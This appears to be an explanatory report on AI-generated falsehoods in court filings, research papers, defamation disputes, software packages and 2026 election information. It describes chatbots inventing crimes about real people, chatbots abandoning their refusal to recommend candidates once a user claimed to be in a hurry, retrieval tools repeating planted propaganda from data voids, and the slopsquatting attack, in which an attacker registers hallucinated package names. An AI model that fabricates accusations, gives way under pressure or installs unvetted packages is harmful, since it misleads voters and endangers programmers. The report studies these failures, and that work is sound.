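The latest trend is unclear. *AI “Hallucinations” Are Now Showing Up in Court Filings* (Legal Reader, 2026) reports 574 American cases in the first half of 2026, already more than the 526 in all of 2025. But *Scholar Warns AI Pitfalls Can Go Beyond Hallucinations* (Keckley, 2026) describes research showing that worldwide numbers fell in both the second and third quarters of 2026. Filers may have become more careful. Recent decisions may also not yet have reached the people who count them, or judges may have stopped writing about a familiar problem.

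### Who pays for a fake case?

The people who cite fabricated cases in court often suffer the consequences, and many of them can't afford a lawyer. Riana Pfefferkorn of Stanford, quoted in Willison (2025), calls it a scandal that free and low-cost AI tools have "betrayed" so many of these people. They are also the least able to check an answer, since many decisions are available only through expensive subscriptions. In one of the earliest examples, a Maine court dismissed a self-represented person's complaint after a filing cited two fabricated cases, and ordered them to pay the other side's legal fees, though the complaint might have failed anyway.

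Invented cases also harm opponents and courts. A lawyer who receives a brief citing a fake case must search until they are confident it doesn't exist, which can take longer than reading a real one. Judge Linda Kevins of New York warned in January 2026 that such errors waste the opposing party's and the court's time and money, and can harm the reputations of judges named on bogus opinions.

Lawyers can limit the damage by admitting the error quickly. According to The Volokh Conspiracy's *After the Hallucination* (2026), Adam Feldman of Legalytics reviewed 100 recent American cases involving lawyers. He found that serious consequences were markedly less common when the lawyer promptly admitted the error, and more common when the lawyer shifted blame or gave misleading explanations. This may be partly because small errors are easier to admit, and Feldman found that nearly all the gravest errors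 led to serious consequences.

Some judges have themselves issued orders containing invented material. Dechert's *AI Hallucinations Take Center Stage* (2026) describes a federal judge's order blocking Mississippi's restrictions on teaching about diversity in public schools. The order cited a nonexistent appeal decision, quoted fabricated legislative text and attributed declarations to fictitious people. The court acknowledged that a law clerk had used an AI tool but called the errors clerical. In October 2026, an appeals court canceled a later injunction and assigned the case to a different judge. It objected to the fabrications and also accused the original court of ignoring the governing law. In Oklahoma, another judge admitted using ChatGPT for research and issuing an order that cited two nonexistent cases.

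Errors in a judge's order are more dangerous than errors in a brief. The opposing side has a strong reason to attack a brief, and the judge can reject it, but an order takes effect unless someone gets it changed.

### Are legal tools getting more reliable?

Free chatbots don't seem to be improving steadily at legal citations. In *Can AI reduce burdens on courts by automatically verifying citations?*, Liu, Stammbach and Henderson gave eight generations of free ChatGPT models about 100 legal drafting tasks and checked more than 8,000 of their citations. Early GPT-4o models did much better than GPT-3.5, but GPT-5.1 did significantly worse than those GPT-4o models and hallucinated 6.57 percent of its citations. At that rate, if errors are independent, about half of briefs with ten citations will contain at least one hallucinated citation. Newer models also cite more cases per document, including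 obscure ones that take longer to check.

Companies such as LexisNexis and Westlaw sell research tools that retrieve real legal documents before answering. UNC Law Library's *Handling Hallucinations* (2026) gives error rates of 17 to 33 percent for such tools, citing a 2025 paper by Varun Magesh and co-authors. These rates don't show that the specialized tools are worse than free ChatGPT, because they are shares of answers rather than of citations and include answers that misstate the law or cite a real case that doesn't support them. The products tested also date from 2024. But lawyers can't rely on these tools without checking. In April 2026, a federal appeals court dealt with errors in a filing by a lawyer who had used Westlaw's CoCounsel, and it warned that products from trusted companies carry the same risk.

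AI can also help find the errors. Liu and colleagues built a test from 1,300 excerpts of legal briefs containing five kinds of planted error. GPT-5, with access to legal databases and the web, caught 83 percent of the errors overall.

| Type of error | Share GPT-5 caught |
|---|---|
| The case doesn't exist | 100% |
| The citation leads to a case with a different name | 97.1% |
| The case is real but doesn't support the claim | 84.0% |
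| The quotation isn't in the case | 82.6% |
| The page number is wrong | 18.2% |

The model did badly on page numbers because free databases often leave out the official ones. The overall result suggests courts could cheaply screen filings for nonexistent cases. However, these percentages don't include false alarms, and every correct citation the software flags gives a clerk more work.

### Invented references in research

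Chatbots have invented research papers since the first versions of ChatGPT. *Detecting and Correcting Reference Hallucinations in Commercial LLMs and Deep Research Agents* (2026) cites a 2023 experiment by Walters and Wilder in which 55 percent of GPT-3.5's references and 18 percent of GPT-4's were entirely fabricated. The fake references always named a real journal, so a reader who recognized the journal might not have looked further.

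Few of these inventions reach publication, but the number is growing. *LLM hallucinations in the wild* (Zhao, Wang and colleagues, 2026) checked 111 million references in 2.5 million papers from four archives. The researchers' software searched two large databases for each title, set aside items that weren't academic papers, and looked up the remaining titles on Google Scholar. Such a search always misses some genuine references, for example those with garbled titles, so the researchers measured how far the share of unmatched references had risen above its level before ChatGPT. By August 2025, the rise was 0.27 percentage points in the journal articles of PubMed Central, 0.21 in the biology archive bioRxiv, 0.39 in arXiv (mainly physics, mathematics and computing) and 1.91 in the social science archive SSRN. The researchers estimate that the four archives received about 147,000 hallucinated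 references in 2025.

The researchers applied the same checks to every year, so the rise can't come from people looking harder, as it could in the court database. AI use is the most plausible cause, since unmatched references were also more common in fields and papers with more signs of AI-assisted writing. But if anything else made titles harder to match after 2022, the researchers would have counted those references as hallucinated too.

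Maxim Topaz of Columbia University and co-authors found a much lower rate in an audit in *The Lancet*. They confirmed 4,046 fabricated references among 97.1 million, or about 1 in 24,000, while Zhao and colleagues' estimate for PubMed Central is about 1 in 370. Topaz's figure covers 2023 to early 2026, and Zhao's covers only August 2025. A bigger reason for the difference is probably that Topaz's team left out references without a standard identifier, as *Practical Neurology* notes. An invented paper has no genuine identifier, so this rule would have excluded many of the fakes. The team also didn't measure how many fabrications its system missed.

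Although the levels they found differed, both teams found a sharp increase from mid-2024. In Topaz's audit, 1 in 2,828 papers from 2023 had at least one fabricated reference, according to Retraction Watch's *One in 277 PubMed-indexed papers in 2026 shows fabricated references, says analysis* (2026). The rate was 1 in 458 in 2025 and 1 in 277 in the first seven weeks of 2026.

The problem is more common at conferences on language technology, even though researchers there should know the risk better than most. Sakai, Kamigaito and Watanabe (2026), in *HalluCitation Matters*, examined 17,842 papers from three leading conferences. The share with an invented reference rose from 0.28 percent in 2024 to 2.59 percent in 2025, and reached 3.7 percent at the last conference of that year. These are minimum figures, because they checked only references that mentioned arXiv or certain conferences. Invented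 references are also increasing in smaller fields. *Testing Our Foundations* (2026) identified 3 at a computing education conference in 2025 and 17 at the same conference in 2026.

### Who checks the references?

Peer reviewers rarely have time to look up every reference, and most affected papers contain only one or two fakes among dozens of real ones. Zhao and colleagues looked up the published versions of 2,241 biology preprints with unmatched references and found that 85 percent of those references were still there. Software helps, but people have to confirm what it flags. Sakai and colleagues' program flagged 2,950 papers, but a manual check found an invented reference in only 295. Most papers with a single flagged reference had no invented ones, while about three-quarters of those with four or more had at least one.

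Authors have started to face penalties for invented citations. The organizers of ACL 2026, one of the conferences in Sakai's study, found more than 100 accepted papers that cited nonexistent work. They rejected all of these papers, and the association's executive later required the authors to go through the normal resubmission process. Some authors may have made an honest mistake, since they can copy an invented reference from Google Scholar or another paper without using AI themselves.

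Copying invented references also makes later checks less reliable. Zhao and colleagues found a growing number of Google Scholar entries that match no real publication but appear in several papers' reference lists. Someone who searches for one of these titles will find it and may conclude that the paper exists. Invented references also distribute credit unfairly, because the real scientists they name tend to be prominent already.

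Companies that sell checking software benefit from alarm about invented citations. Fortune (2026) reports that GPTZero found 50 hallucinated citations in papers under review for the AI conference ICLR, which then hired the company to check future submissions. This gives GPTZero a reason to publicize its findings, but other people can check them by looking up the references.

In May 2025, the White House published a report on children's health that cited several papers that don't exist. One of them listed the epidemiologist Katherine Keyes as an author, but she said she hadn't written it. Officials blamed formatting and replaced the report with a corrected version. They didn't confirm that anyone had used AI, although some web addresses in the report contained a tag associated with ChatGPT. Journalists checked the citations, but parents who read the first version had no easy way to know which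 claims lacked a source.

### False accusations against real people

A model can invent an accusation much as it invents a court case. Its training text contains many lawsuits and news reports in which a name is followed by an alleged crime. If a question suggests that kind of text and the training text contains little about the person, the model may supply a typical crime, date and sentence. A model that retrieves articles can make a different error, attributing one company's legal trouble to another in the same business.

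The first explanation fits the case of Mark Walters, an American radio host. In 2023, a journalist gave ChatGPT a link to a lawsuit brought by a gun-rights group and asked for a summary. ChatGPT couldn't open the link, but it eventually wrote that the suit accused Walters of embezzling from the group. The suit had nothing to do with him. In Norway, Arve Hjalmar Holmen asked ChatGPT who he was, and it replied that he had murdered two of his sons. It correctly gave his home town and the number and sex of his children, which would have made the story more convincing to anyone who knew him.

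The table shows what happened in these and three other disputes. Robby Starbuck is a conservative activist, Wolf River Electric is a solar company in Minnesota, and noyb is an Austrian privacy group that complained to Norway's data protection authority on Holmen's behalf.

| Person or company | False statement | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Mark Walters | ChatGPT: accused of embezzlement | Court ruled for OpenAI, May 2025 |
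| Robby Starbuck | Meta AI: took part in the 2021 Capitol riot | Settled with Meta, August 2025 |
| Robby Starbuck | Google's AI: accused of sexual assault | Undecided at the end of 2025 |
| Wolf River Electric | Google's AI Overviews: sued by the state attorney general | Undecided at the end of 2025 |
| Arve Hjalmar Holmen | ChatGPT: murdered two of his sons | Undecided at the end of 2025 |

Walters lost partly because the journalist soon realized that the accusation was false and never published it, and because Walters couldn't show that it had harmed him. The Georgia court also held that a reasonable reader wouldn't have taken the answer as fact, given OpenAI's warnings that ChatGPT makes mistakes. Wolf River has a stronger claim of loss because it says customers canceled contracts after seeing Google's summary.

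A German regional court took a different view of such warnings in June 2026, after Google's AI Overviews had falsely linked two publishing companies to scams. Semafor's *German court rules on Google AI liability* reports that Google argued users could check the answers themselves. The court replied that the summaries would be pointless if users had to do that, and ruled that the summaries were Google's own content. The court's reasoning seems better suited to how people use these products, since most readers followed a chatbot's wrong answers even in experiments that rewarded them for accuracy. A warning also doesn't help the person named in a false answer, because that person doesn't see it.

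The Norwegian complaint relies on European data protection law, which requires companies to keep personal data accurate. Unlike an American defamation plaintiff, Holmen doesn't have to prove that anyone believed the story or that OpenAI was careless. This could matter for private individuals, who rarely learn what a chatbot has told an employer or a neighbor about them. The known disputes come from people who happened to see the false statement and had the money or support to pursue it, so they aren't a reliable measure of how common such accusations are.

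### Invented software packages

Programmers build most software partly from packages, which are ready-made code. They type a package's name, and the computer downloads whatever is registered under that name in a public registry. If a chatbot recommends a package that doesn't exist, the installation normally fails and the programmer loses a few minutes. But almost anyone can register an unused name. An attacker could ask models many programming questions, note which invented names keep appearing, and upload malicious code under one of them. Anyone who followed a chatbot's advice to install that package would install the attacker's code. Security researchers call this slopsquatting.

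In 2023, the security researcher Bar Lanyado noticed that models often recommended a nonexistent package called "huggingface-cli". To test whether people would download it, he uploaded an empty package under that name, and it received more than 30,000 downloads in three months. Automated systems also download new packages, so the total doesn't show how many programmers were misled by chatbots. But the fake name clearly misled some people, because the installation instructions for a research project at the Chinese company Alibaba included it.

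Spracklen and co-authors measured how often models invent software package names in *We Have a Package for You!* (2025). About 20 percent of the packages the models recommended didn't exist, and the invented names included more than 205,000 different ones. The rate averaged 5.2 percent for commercial models and 21.7 percent for openly available ones. Some of the models were already old, including CodeLlama from 2023, so current rates may be much lower.

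As of July 2026, nobody had reported a real attack using this method. But an attack could go unnoticed, since a programmer who finds malicious code months later may not remember that a chatbot suggested the package. An attack would harm the programmer first, then everyone who uses the software they wrote. The risk may increase as more programmers use AI agents that choose and install packages themselves, because a person then has less chance to notice an unfamiliar name.

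## What do AI falsehoods do to news, elections and public debate?

A false answer about politics can affect people who never used a chatbot, because everyone has to live with the result of an election. Researchers have measured how often chatbots get news and voting information wrong, but they know much less about how those errors affect public opinion or votes.

### How accurate are chatbots about the news?

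The best-known audit of AI answers about the news is *News Integrity in AI Assistants* (2025), by the BBC and the European Broadcasting Union, an association of public broadcasters. Journalists at 22 broadcasters in 18 countries graded about 3,000 answers from ChatGPT, Copilot, Gemini and Perplexity on accuracy, sourcing, context and separation of opinion from fact. They found at least one significant problem in 45 percent of answers. Sourcing problems were the most common, at 31 percent, while 20 percent had major accuracy problems such as invented details or outdated facts. Some answers named Francis as pope weeks after he had died. The broadcasters have an interest in the result, since chatbots use their reporting and compete for their audiences.

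A combined failure rate like 45 percent rises as more kinds of fault are counted. In May 2026 Forum AI, a start-up that evaluates AI models, published a test of ChatGPT, Gemini, Claude and Grok. The Star's *Chatbots struggle with news accuracy and sourcing ahead of US midterms* (2026) reports that 90 percent of their answers about elections failed on accuracy, bias or choice of sources. About 36 percent of the election answers contained a factual error. The other failing answers had a different fault, either a partisan slant or a poor source. Anchor Change's *Voters are using AI to fact-check*, a newsletter by one of Forum AI's experts, nevertheless turned the 90 percent figure into the headline claim that the tools are "wrong 90% of the time".

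Chatbots can also get a fact right but credit the wrong publisher. In a 2025 test by Columbia University's Tow Center for Digital Journalism, researchers asked chatbots to identify the sources of excerpts from news articles. ChatGPT Search attempted all 200 questions and got 28 percent completely right and 57 percent completely wrong, according to The Next Web's *ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini and Grok are not ready to brief American voters* (2026). Perplexity did best but was wrong 37 percent of the time.

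NewsGuard, a company that rates the reliability of news sites, tests whether chatbots repeat false claims that are already circulating. For each claim, testers write a neutral question, a question that assumes the claim is true, and a request from someone who openly wants to spread it (Sankaran, 2024, *Top AI chatbots are beginning to spew Russian propaganda, report warns*). The Next Web reports that ten leading chatbots repeated false claims 18 percent of the time in August 2024 and 35 percent a year later. Some of those failures were responses to testers who asked for disinformation, so the rate overstates how often chatbots repeat false claims when asked ordinary questions.

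The doubling also gives an incomplete picture, because the chatbots declined to answer 31 percent of prompts in 2024 and none in 2025, according to NewsGuard's report. With more prompts answered, the share that got a correct reply also rose, from 51 to 65 percent. Among the prompts the chatbots answered, the failure rate rose by about a third, from 26 to 35 percent.

Chatbots did better in a newer test, for which NPR and NewsGuard wrote 30 questions based on false stories that China, Iran and Russia had spread since December 2025. One question was why Ukraine had bombed a historic monastery, which Russia had in fact shelled. NPR's *We tested how AI chatbots would handle foreign propaganda* (2026) reports that the chatbots debunked the false stories about three-quarters of the time. They also failed less often than ordinary search engines, even though NPR graded search engines leniently. A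 search engine failed only if every relevant link on its first page gave false information, so one accurate link was enough to pass, even if few readers would click it.

The AI summaries at the top of search results did worse than the links below them. Google's summaries debunked most of the stories, while Bing's debunked fewer than half. Google objected that such questions are rare and that many of the "failed" answers included useful context and links. The first point is fair, because the test covers only questions where someone has tried to mislead the public, but the links help only if people follow them.

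### Why the midterm audits disagree

Several groups tested chatbots before the American midterm elections of November 3, 2026. The largest audit, by the nonprofit Innovating for the Public Good (IFPG), covered 151,872 answers from seven AI products about 63 close races (Gardner, 2026, *New Analysis Finds AI Platforms Providing Voters With Inaccurate, Outdated Election Information*). Forum AI tested eight models. For *We asked AI chatbots to make voter guides*, Washington Post journalists Schaul and Duncan (2026) had six chatbots produce more than 3,000 voter guides for addresses in every US county. The Brennan Center for Justice, a nonpartisan policy institute, tested how chatbots respond to election conspiracy theories.

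| Audit | What the researchers counted | Rate |
|---|---|---|
| IFPG, all questions | Answers with a clear factual error | 5.1% |
| IFPG, all questions | Answers with a clear error or a misleading claim | 10.9% |
| IFPG, how to vote | Outdated or inaccurate answers | 13.9% |
| Washington Post | Wrong district, among guides that named one | 22% |
| Brennan Center | Answers with at least one factual error | 32.5% |
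| Forum AI | Answers with at least one factual error | nearly 40% |
| Washington Post | Guides that named no district | 48% |

The last figure, 48 percent, is the share of guides that didn't say which congressional district the address was in. Wilkins (2026), in *ChatGPT Is Giving Voters Ludicrous Misinformation Right as the Midterms Hit*, mistakenly calls it an error rate. About 41 percent of guides named the right district and about 11 percent named the wrong one. Voters can look up the district if a guide leaves it out, but a guide with the wrong district directs them to candidates they can't vote for. ChatGPT, Google's AI Mode and Perplexity named the wrong district least often, mainly because they usually didn't name one. Claude and Amazon's Alexa+ got it wrong for more than one address in five.

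The gap between IFPG and Forum AI is harder to explain. IFPG's 5.1 percent covers only clear errors, and the rate doubles when misleading claims are included. IFPG also asked about many subjects, including candidates' backgrounds and who was winning, while both audits found more errors in answers about how to vote. The rates also depend on which products were tested, since Claude and Copilot produced three-quarters of IFPG's clear errors. On questions about voting, Claude gave wrong or outdated information one time in three, Copilot one in four and ChatGPT one in ten, according to NPR's *AI chatbots are becoming political advisers. Their answers can mislead voters* (2026). Longer answers would also raise Forum AI's rate, because Forum AI counts any answer with at least one error.

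The published coverage doesn't show which of these reasons matters most. Infobae's *Casi el 40% de las respuestas de chatbots sobre las elecciones* (2026) points out that the news agency AFP, which publicized Forum AI's result, didn't report how many questions the company asked or how it scored the answers. Forum AI also makes its money evaluating models, so it benefits when people believe models need outside evaluation. IFPG's figure deserves more weight because its sample and categories are public, but it too depends on what the graders considered clear.

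Some AI errors about voting rules could keep people from voting. AFP reported that when Forum AI asked Gemini 3.6 Flash about voting in Pennsylvania, the model gave November 3 as the last day to request a mail-in ballot. The real deadline was a week earlier, so a voter who relied on the answer could have requested a ballot too late. In IFPG's audit, Claude gave voters in a Michigan district registration deadlines later than the real ones. Errors in 5.9 percent of answers could have led someone to miss a deadline, skip a required step or go to vote on the wrong day.

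### What the developers say

Anthropic objected that IFPG had sent some of its questions through an application programming interface (API), the connection that software developers use, where some of Claude's safeguards may not have been active. IFPG replied that it had compared the API with Claude's website and found similar results. Anthropic's objection is reasonable in principle because companies add election features to their consumer products. OpenAI and Anthropic both have agreements with Democracy Works, a nonprofit that supplies official voting information. But those agreements didn't prevent the mistakes the Washington Post found. A full account of IFPG's comparison would settle the matter better than either side's summary.

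Some companies changed their products instead of disputing the results. Amazon said it had found the cause of Alexa's errors and paused its voter guides. Microsoft said it had improved Copilot's answers about elections. Months after Representative Steny Hoyer announced his retirement, Google's AI Mode told a Maryland voter that he was facing a challenger, yet Google said its systems automatically check AI Mode's claims against trusted data.

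Most of the voter guides included a warning about possible errors or directed people to official tools. The warning often came after hundreds of words of confidently stated detail, and earlier experiments suggest that such general warnings have little effect.

### Have election answers improved since 2024?

The dispute over APIs goes back to the first well-known audit. *Seeking Reliable Election Information?* (Angwin, Nelson and Palta, 2024) describes a test in which election officials and AI researchers rated answers from five models. They judged more than half inaccurate and 40 percent harmful, according to AP's *Chatbots' inaccurate, misleading responses about U.S. elections* (2024). One answer from Meta's Llama 2 was that Californians could vote by text message, which isn't legal anywhere in the country. Four of the five models gave the wrong answer that Nevada voters couldn't register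 in the last weeks before an election. Meta replied that Llama 2 was a model for developers and that its consumer product usually sent people to election authorities, according to CBS News' *AI chatbots are serving up wildly inaccurate election information, new study says*.

These figures can't be compared directly with those from 2026, because the questions and the graders were different. States United, a nonprofit that works on election administration, provides a better comparison because it tested the same two products twice. In 2025 it collected 497 answers from ChatGPT and Google's AI search in six states. According to CyberScoop, 8.2 percent of ChatGPT's answers and 6.9 percent of Google's contained factual errors. States United found no factual errors in a second round in 2026, which covered three of the six states.

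That improvement is probably real but smaller than it looks. States United's *AI and Elections* (2026) reports that from about February 2, Google replaced many written summaries with lists of links, especially for questions about elections. A list of links contains few claims that could be wrong. The organization also found that many answers were still incomplete. An answer that leaves out an identification requirement can keep someone from voting even if every sentence in it is true.

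Voters who ask AI models about elections in Spanish get worse answers than those who ask in English. The Institute for Strategic Dialogue (ISD), which studies extremism and disinformation, put 2,400 questions about voting in ten states to six models. ISD's *Chatbots and the Ballot Box* (2026) reports that accuracy on general questions was 16 percent lower in Spanish than in English. The drop was more than 20 percent for Gemini, DeepSeek and Meta's Muse Spark and 7 percent for GPT-5.5. Spanish answers often had the main point right but lacked exceptions and details voters would need. In an earlier test reported by Fortune (2024), more than half of the Spanish answers contained incorrect information, compared with 43 percent of the English ones.

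### Conspiracy theories and voting advice

Chatbots are better at rejecting well-known falsehoods than at giving local details. The Brennan Center found that leading chatbots refused to endorse common conspiracy theories, such as the claim that voting machines are rigged, even when testers persisted. The center described the chatbots as "sympathetic listeners" to skeptical users and suggested they could help fight election disinformation. MundoNow's *Voters Turn to AI Ahead of 2026 Elections* (2026) adds that about a third of the same answers contained a factual error and about a third had citation problems.

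The two results are compatible. Thousands of articles have debunked the claims about voting machines, so the correct answer is common in the training text and easy to find by searching. A county's early voting hours appear on only a few pages and change between elections. The Brennan Center's testers also had no history on the service, and a long conversation or a stored profile can make a model more agreeable.

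Audits with fixed questions also miss what voters want to know. In October 2026, Yale researchers let about 2,500 people in 35 states, all of whom already used chatbots at least weekly, talk to ChatGPT, Claude, Grok or Gemini about their Senate race. Asharq Al-Awsat's *دراسة أميركية* reports that most asked for basic facts, such as who was running, but 36 percent asked for help choosing a candidate. When users did not share their own views, only Grok recommended a candidate with any regularity, in 14 percent of conversations. After users shared their views, ChatGPT recommended a candidate in 79 percent of conversations and Claude in 40 percent.

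A Princeton team got a very different result for ChatGPT when it sent identical questions through the personal accounts of 160 users in five states with close Senate races (CITP Blog, *After the election, ChatGPT will (sometimes) tell you*, 2026). Before the election, ChatGPT named a better match for a user's stated priority in only 2 of 576 answers. About a week after the election, the team asked through 167 users' accounts whom the user should have voted for, and ChatGPT named a better match in 34 of 616 answers.

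The number of messages probably explains much of the difference. The Princeton team graded the reply to a single question, while the Yale participants could keep talking. NPR's reporters also got different answers by continuing the conversation when they posed as voters in New York. Claude, ChatGPT, Gemini, Grok and Meta AI all declined at first to recommend candidates, so an audit that stopped after one question would have recorded five refusals. After the user claimed to be in a hurry, all but Gemini supplied a list.

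A recommendation isn't necessarily misinformation. Someone who cares most about abortion and asks which candidate shares their position may get a correct and useful answer. The Yale study didn't measure whether the recommendations were accurate or biased, so it can't show how many users ended up with a candidate who disagreed with them. The Princeton study tested for slant. With ChatGPT's memory switched on, answers leaned toward the user's own party by 0.08 standard deviations after the election, a difference that could be due to chance. Even if the lean is real, it is too small to have mattered much to anyone's vote.

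### How planted claims get into answers

A propagandist can get a claim into a chatbot's answers just by publishing it where a web search will find it, preferably on a subject that few reliable pages cover. Researchers call this lack of coverage a data void. Reliable outlets take hours or days to investigate a new accusation, and until they publish, the only pages about it may be the ones that spread it.

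The most prominent case of the 2026 midterms began on October 20, when a video appeared in which a supposed former student accused James Talarico, the Democratic candidate for the Senate in Texas, of sexual misconduct. The accusation was unfounded, and the video was probably made with AI. Researchers connected it to Storm-1516, a Russia-linked group that had made a similar false accusation against Governor Tim Walz in 2024. According to the Council on Foreign Relations' *AI Chatbots Could Lend Influence Campaigns New Credibility*, more than 850,000 people viewed the video in its first day, before X suspended the account that posted it.

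Almost 24 hours after the video appeared, NewsGuard asked AI tools whether anyone had accused Talarico of sexual abuse. Gemini, Copilot and Google's AI Overview repeated the claim, and the AI Overview cited pages that didn't mention the subject. The question was difficult in one way, because a literal "yes" was close to the truth. Someone had accused him in the video, but voters needed to know that the video was fabricated.

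By the time AFP repeated the test, fact-checkers had debunked the video and the tools cited them. Microsoft said little reliable information had been available when NewsGuard ran its test, and Google said its systems had quickly updated. Both explanations are plausible, but the weakness remains that tools using retrieval can pick up a lie immediately and a correction only after somebody has written one. Early voting in Texas had started the day before the video appeared, so some people may have voted before fact-checkers debunked it. A tool could avoid much of the problem by reporting that it had found only thin or unverified sources.

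AI systems make similar errors about fast-moving news even when no propagandist is involved. After Joe Biden withdrew from the 2024 presidential race, Grok generated answers in which the deadline for putting a new candidate on the ballot had already passed in several states. The Brennan Center explains that this was false because Biden hadn't yet become the official nominee, so there was nobody to replace.

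Propagandists may not need to target chatbots. NewsGuard warned in 2025 that a Russian network was flooding the web with articles to influence models. When Alyukov and colleagues tested this idea the same year in *LLMs grooming or data voids?*, four chatbots repeated Kremlin disinformation in only about 5 percent of answers. The chatbots referred to the network's sites mostly when answering narrow questions that better sources hadn't covered. On this evidence, publishing many false articles achieves little on topics that already have good reporting, though a few may be enough on topics that lack it.

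American campaigns and their supporters use the same opening. NPR's *Websites pretending to be local news are boosting Democratic candidates* (2026) reports that when reporters asked ChatGPT which House candidates in a Michigan district cared about affordability, it put the Democrat Sean McCann first and cited the Kalamazoo Beacon. The Beacon presents itself as a local news site, but all 16 of its stories were about McCann. It belonged to a group of 37 such sites, most of them promoting Democrats, and NPR couldn't establish who ran them. Everything the Beacon published about McCann's plans may have been correct, but a test of factual accuracy wouldn't detect that the reader was misled about who was behind it.

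### AI-written text and the loop back into models

Some of the inaccurate pages that chatbots find were written by chatbots. ChatGPT gave the wrong congressional district for an address in Burke County, Georgia, citing myvotega.com, a site that labels much of its content as AI-generated. The site's owner was surprised to be a source, telling the Washington Post, "I'm just a guy with a laptop," and he corrected the page. In cases like this, a falsehood passes from one model to another within days, without retraining or any intent to deceive.

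Estimates of how much web text AI has written depend on what counts as AI-written. Graphite, a marketing firm, ran an AI detector on 65,000 English-language articles from a public archive of web pages. It reported in 2025 that AI had written about half of new articles by late 2024, and that the share then leveled off. Ahrefs examined 900,000 new pages from April 2025 and found some AI-written text on 74 percent of them, but only 2.5 percent were entirely AI-written. Detectors make mistakes, and both firms sell services to people who publish online. AI-written text also isn't necessarily false, and people see less of it than these shares suggest. Graphite found that humans had written 86 percent of the articles in Google's search results.

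Future models will learn from AI-generated text. In *AI models collapse when trained on recursively generated data* (2024), Shumailov and colleagues trained a small language model on text from an earlier version of itself and repeated the process for several generations. The output got steadily worse. Rare content disappeared first, because a model produces unusual statements less often than people do, so each new model has fewer of them to learn from. If the same happened on the web, the damage would be greatest for obscure facts, which models already invent most often.

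However, the experiment is a poor forecast because it mostly replaced human text with model text. When the researchers kept 10 percent of the original data, the damage was much smaller. In *Is Model Collapse Inevitable?*, Gerstgrasser and colleagues (2024) found that models didn't collapse if each generation's text was added to the human text instead of replacing it, which is closer to what happens online. Developers can also filter their data. A general collapse therefore looks avoidable, but filtering for quality won't necessarily remove a well-written page that gives the wrong district.

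### Do people trust what they find?

Americans are wary of AI as a source of political information. In a survey by the nonpartisan National Conference on Citizenship, 40 percent trusted AI tools for information about when, where and how to vote, as AFP reports. Sixty percent trusted them only a little or not at all to be unbiased about candidates. Verasight's *Views on AI in elections* (2026), a survey of 1,000 adults, found that 63 percent were uncomfortable using a chatbot to help choose a candidate. This distrust may not protect people much, since participants in experiments often followed wrong answers they could have checked.

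Survey data don't suggest a general collapse of trust in news, despite the broader worry that AI falsehoods will make people doubt accurate news too. The Reuters Institute's *Digital News Report 2025*, a survey in 48 countries and regions, found that 58 percent of people worried about telling true from false online. But 40 percent said they trusted most news most of the time, the same share as in the previous two years, even though chatbots had spread quickly in that time. The average could hide losses in some countries.

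Doubt about what is real can lead people to use reliable sources more. In an experiment with the German newspaper *Süddeutsche Zeitung*, Campante and colleagues (2025) showed some readers how hard it is to tell real photographs from AI-generated ones. Those readers then trusted news less, including the newspaper's own, but they visited its website slightly more often and were less likely to cancel their subscriptions months later. These readers already had a serious newspaper, so the result may not apply to people who have no source they rely on.

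### Have AI falsehoods changed an election?

No study has shown that false answers from AI changed votes or beliefs across a population. Some researchers think large effects are unlikely. In *Misinformation reloaded?* (2023), Felix Simon, Sacha Altay and Hugo Mercier replied to three common fears about generative AI:

- More misinformation will be available. They answered that there was already far more than anyone could read, and that most of it reaches a small group of people who look for it.
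- It will be more convincing. They answered that people who spread falsehoods could already make convincing ones with ordinary tools and mostly didn't bother.
- It will be tailored to each person. They answered that tailoring had added little to political persuasion, and that the message still has to reach someone who will pay attention.

After a year with elections in dozens of countries, Simon and Altay argued in *Don't Panic (Yet)* (2025) that the predicted wave of AI deception had not decided any of those elections.

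Usage figures support them. In October 2026, 8 percent of Americans told the Pew Research Center they had used chatbots for information about that year's elections. Pew's *Relatively few Americans are getting news from AI chatbots like ChatGPT*, based on a survey of 5,153 adults in August 2025, found that 9 percent got news from chatbots at least sometimes and 75 percent never did. Mediaite's *Overhyped?* reported that 1 percent turned to a chatbot first for breaking news. Far more people probably saw the video about Talarico on X than learned of it from Gemini or Copilot.

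Other surveys give higher numbers. The National Conference on Citizenship survey, which didn't limit its question to chatbots or to one election, found that two in five people had used AI tools to look for election information. Caucus AI's *Who's Asking AI About the 2026 Election?* (2026) reports that 15 percent of registered voters planned to ask chatbots for political information and that many more would see AI answers in Google's results. According to ISD, 60 percent of Americans read AI summaries in search results. Most of them didn't intend to consult an AI, so surveys about chatbots undercount the people who get information from AI.

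The strongest reply to the sceptics is that their argument about demand applies better to disinformation than to wrong answers. Few people want to read false stories, so most people see few of them. But a voter who asks an AI system for a registration deadline wants the right date and may still get a wrong one. The sceptics' critics also cite experiments in which conversations with AI shifted political opinions, though researchers had told those models to persuade, and the effects mostly faded within months.

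The possible effect of wrong voting information can be roughly estimated. Eight percent of American adults is about 22 million people. If each asked one question about how to vote, and 5.9 percent of the answers could mislead a voter, about 1.3 million people would have received a misleading answer. Most would have learned the right date elsewhere or voted without needing it. If one in a hundred failed to vote as a result (a guess, since nobody has measured it), about 13,000 people would have lost their vote, or roughly 30 in each House district. That would seriously harm those people but would almost never change who won.

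To change a result, errors also have to favor one side. A wrong deadline in Michigan reduces both parties' votes. Slanted answers and planted claims can favor one party, as can errors that mainly affect one group of voters, such as those who ask in Spanish. A shift of half a percentage point could decide a close race, but an ordinary poll of 1,000 people has a margin of error of about three points and couldn't detect it. The lack of evidence for an effect therefore makes large swings doubtful but does very little to rule out small ones.
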